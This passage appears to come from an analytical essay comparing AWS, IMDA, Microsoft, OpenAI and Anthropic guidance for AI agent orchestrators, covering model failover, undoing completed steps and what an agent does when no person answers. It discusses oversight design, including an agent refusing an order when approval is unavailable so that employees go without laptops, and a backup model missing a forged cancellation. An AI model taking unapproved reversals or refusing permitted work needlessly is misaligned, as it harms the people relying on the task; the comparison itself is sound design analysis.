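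AWS and IMDA also differ on switching language models. AWS would let a different model take over automatically, and its example replaces a model with a smaller one. IMDA treats a change of model as a trigger for review, possibly a full one, because a small change can have large effects in a complex system. The company can satisfy both by testing the backup model in advance with the same tasks and permissions. If it hasn't, a failure may leave the orchestrator checking A's cancellation with a model that is worse at spotting a forgery.

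AWS and Microsoft also seem to differ about undoing work, because they address cases in which different parties decide what to undo. AWS recommends recovery workflows that include compensating transactions, like those in Garcia-Molina and Salem's scheme. Engineers write these workflows beforehand, and ordinary software can run them. In Microsoft's test, a model should leave completed steps alone rather than start reversing them on its own initiative. If the company has approved the release of a reservation with B as part of the plan, the orchestrator can release it without improvising.

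The texts differ most on what an agent should do when it needs a person and nobody answers. IMDA recommends refusing the action, and OpenAI's deadline eventually ends the whole task. Anthropic would have Claude continue with other useful work. AWS's chain ends with manual escalation and has no further step. These approaches are compatible as long as the other work is harmless and the blocked action can wait. If B's quotation expires at 17:00, the orchestrator stays within its authority by refusing the order, but the employees may have no laptops in June.
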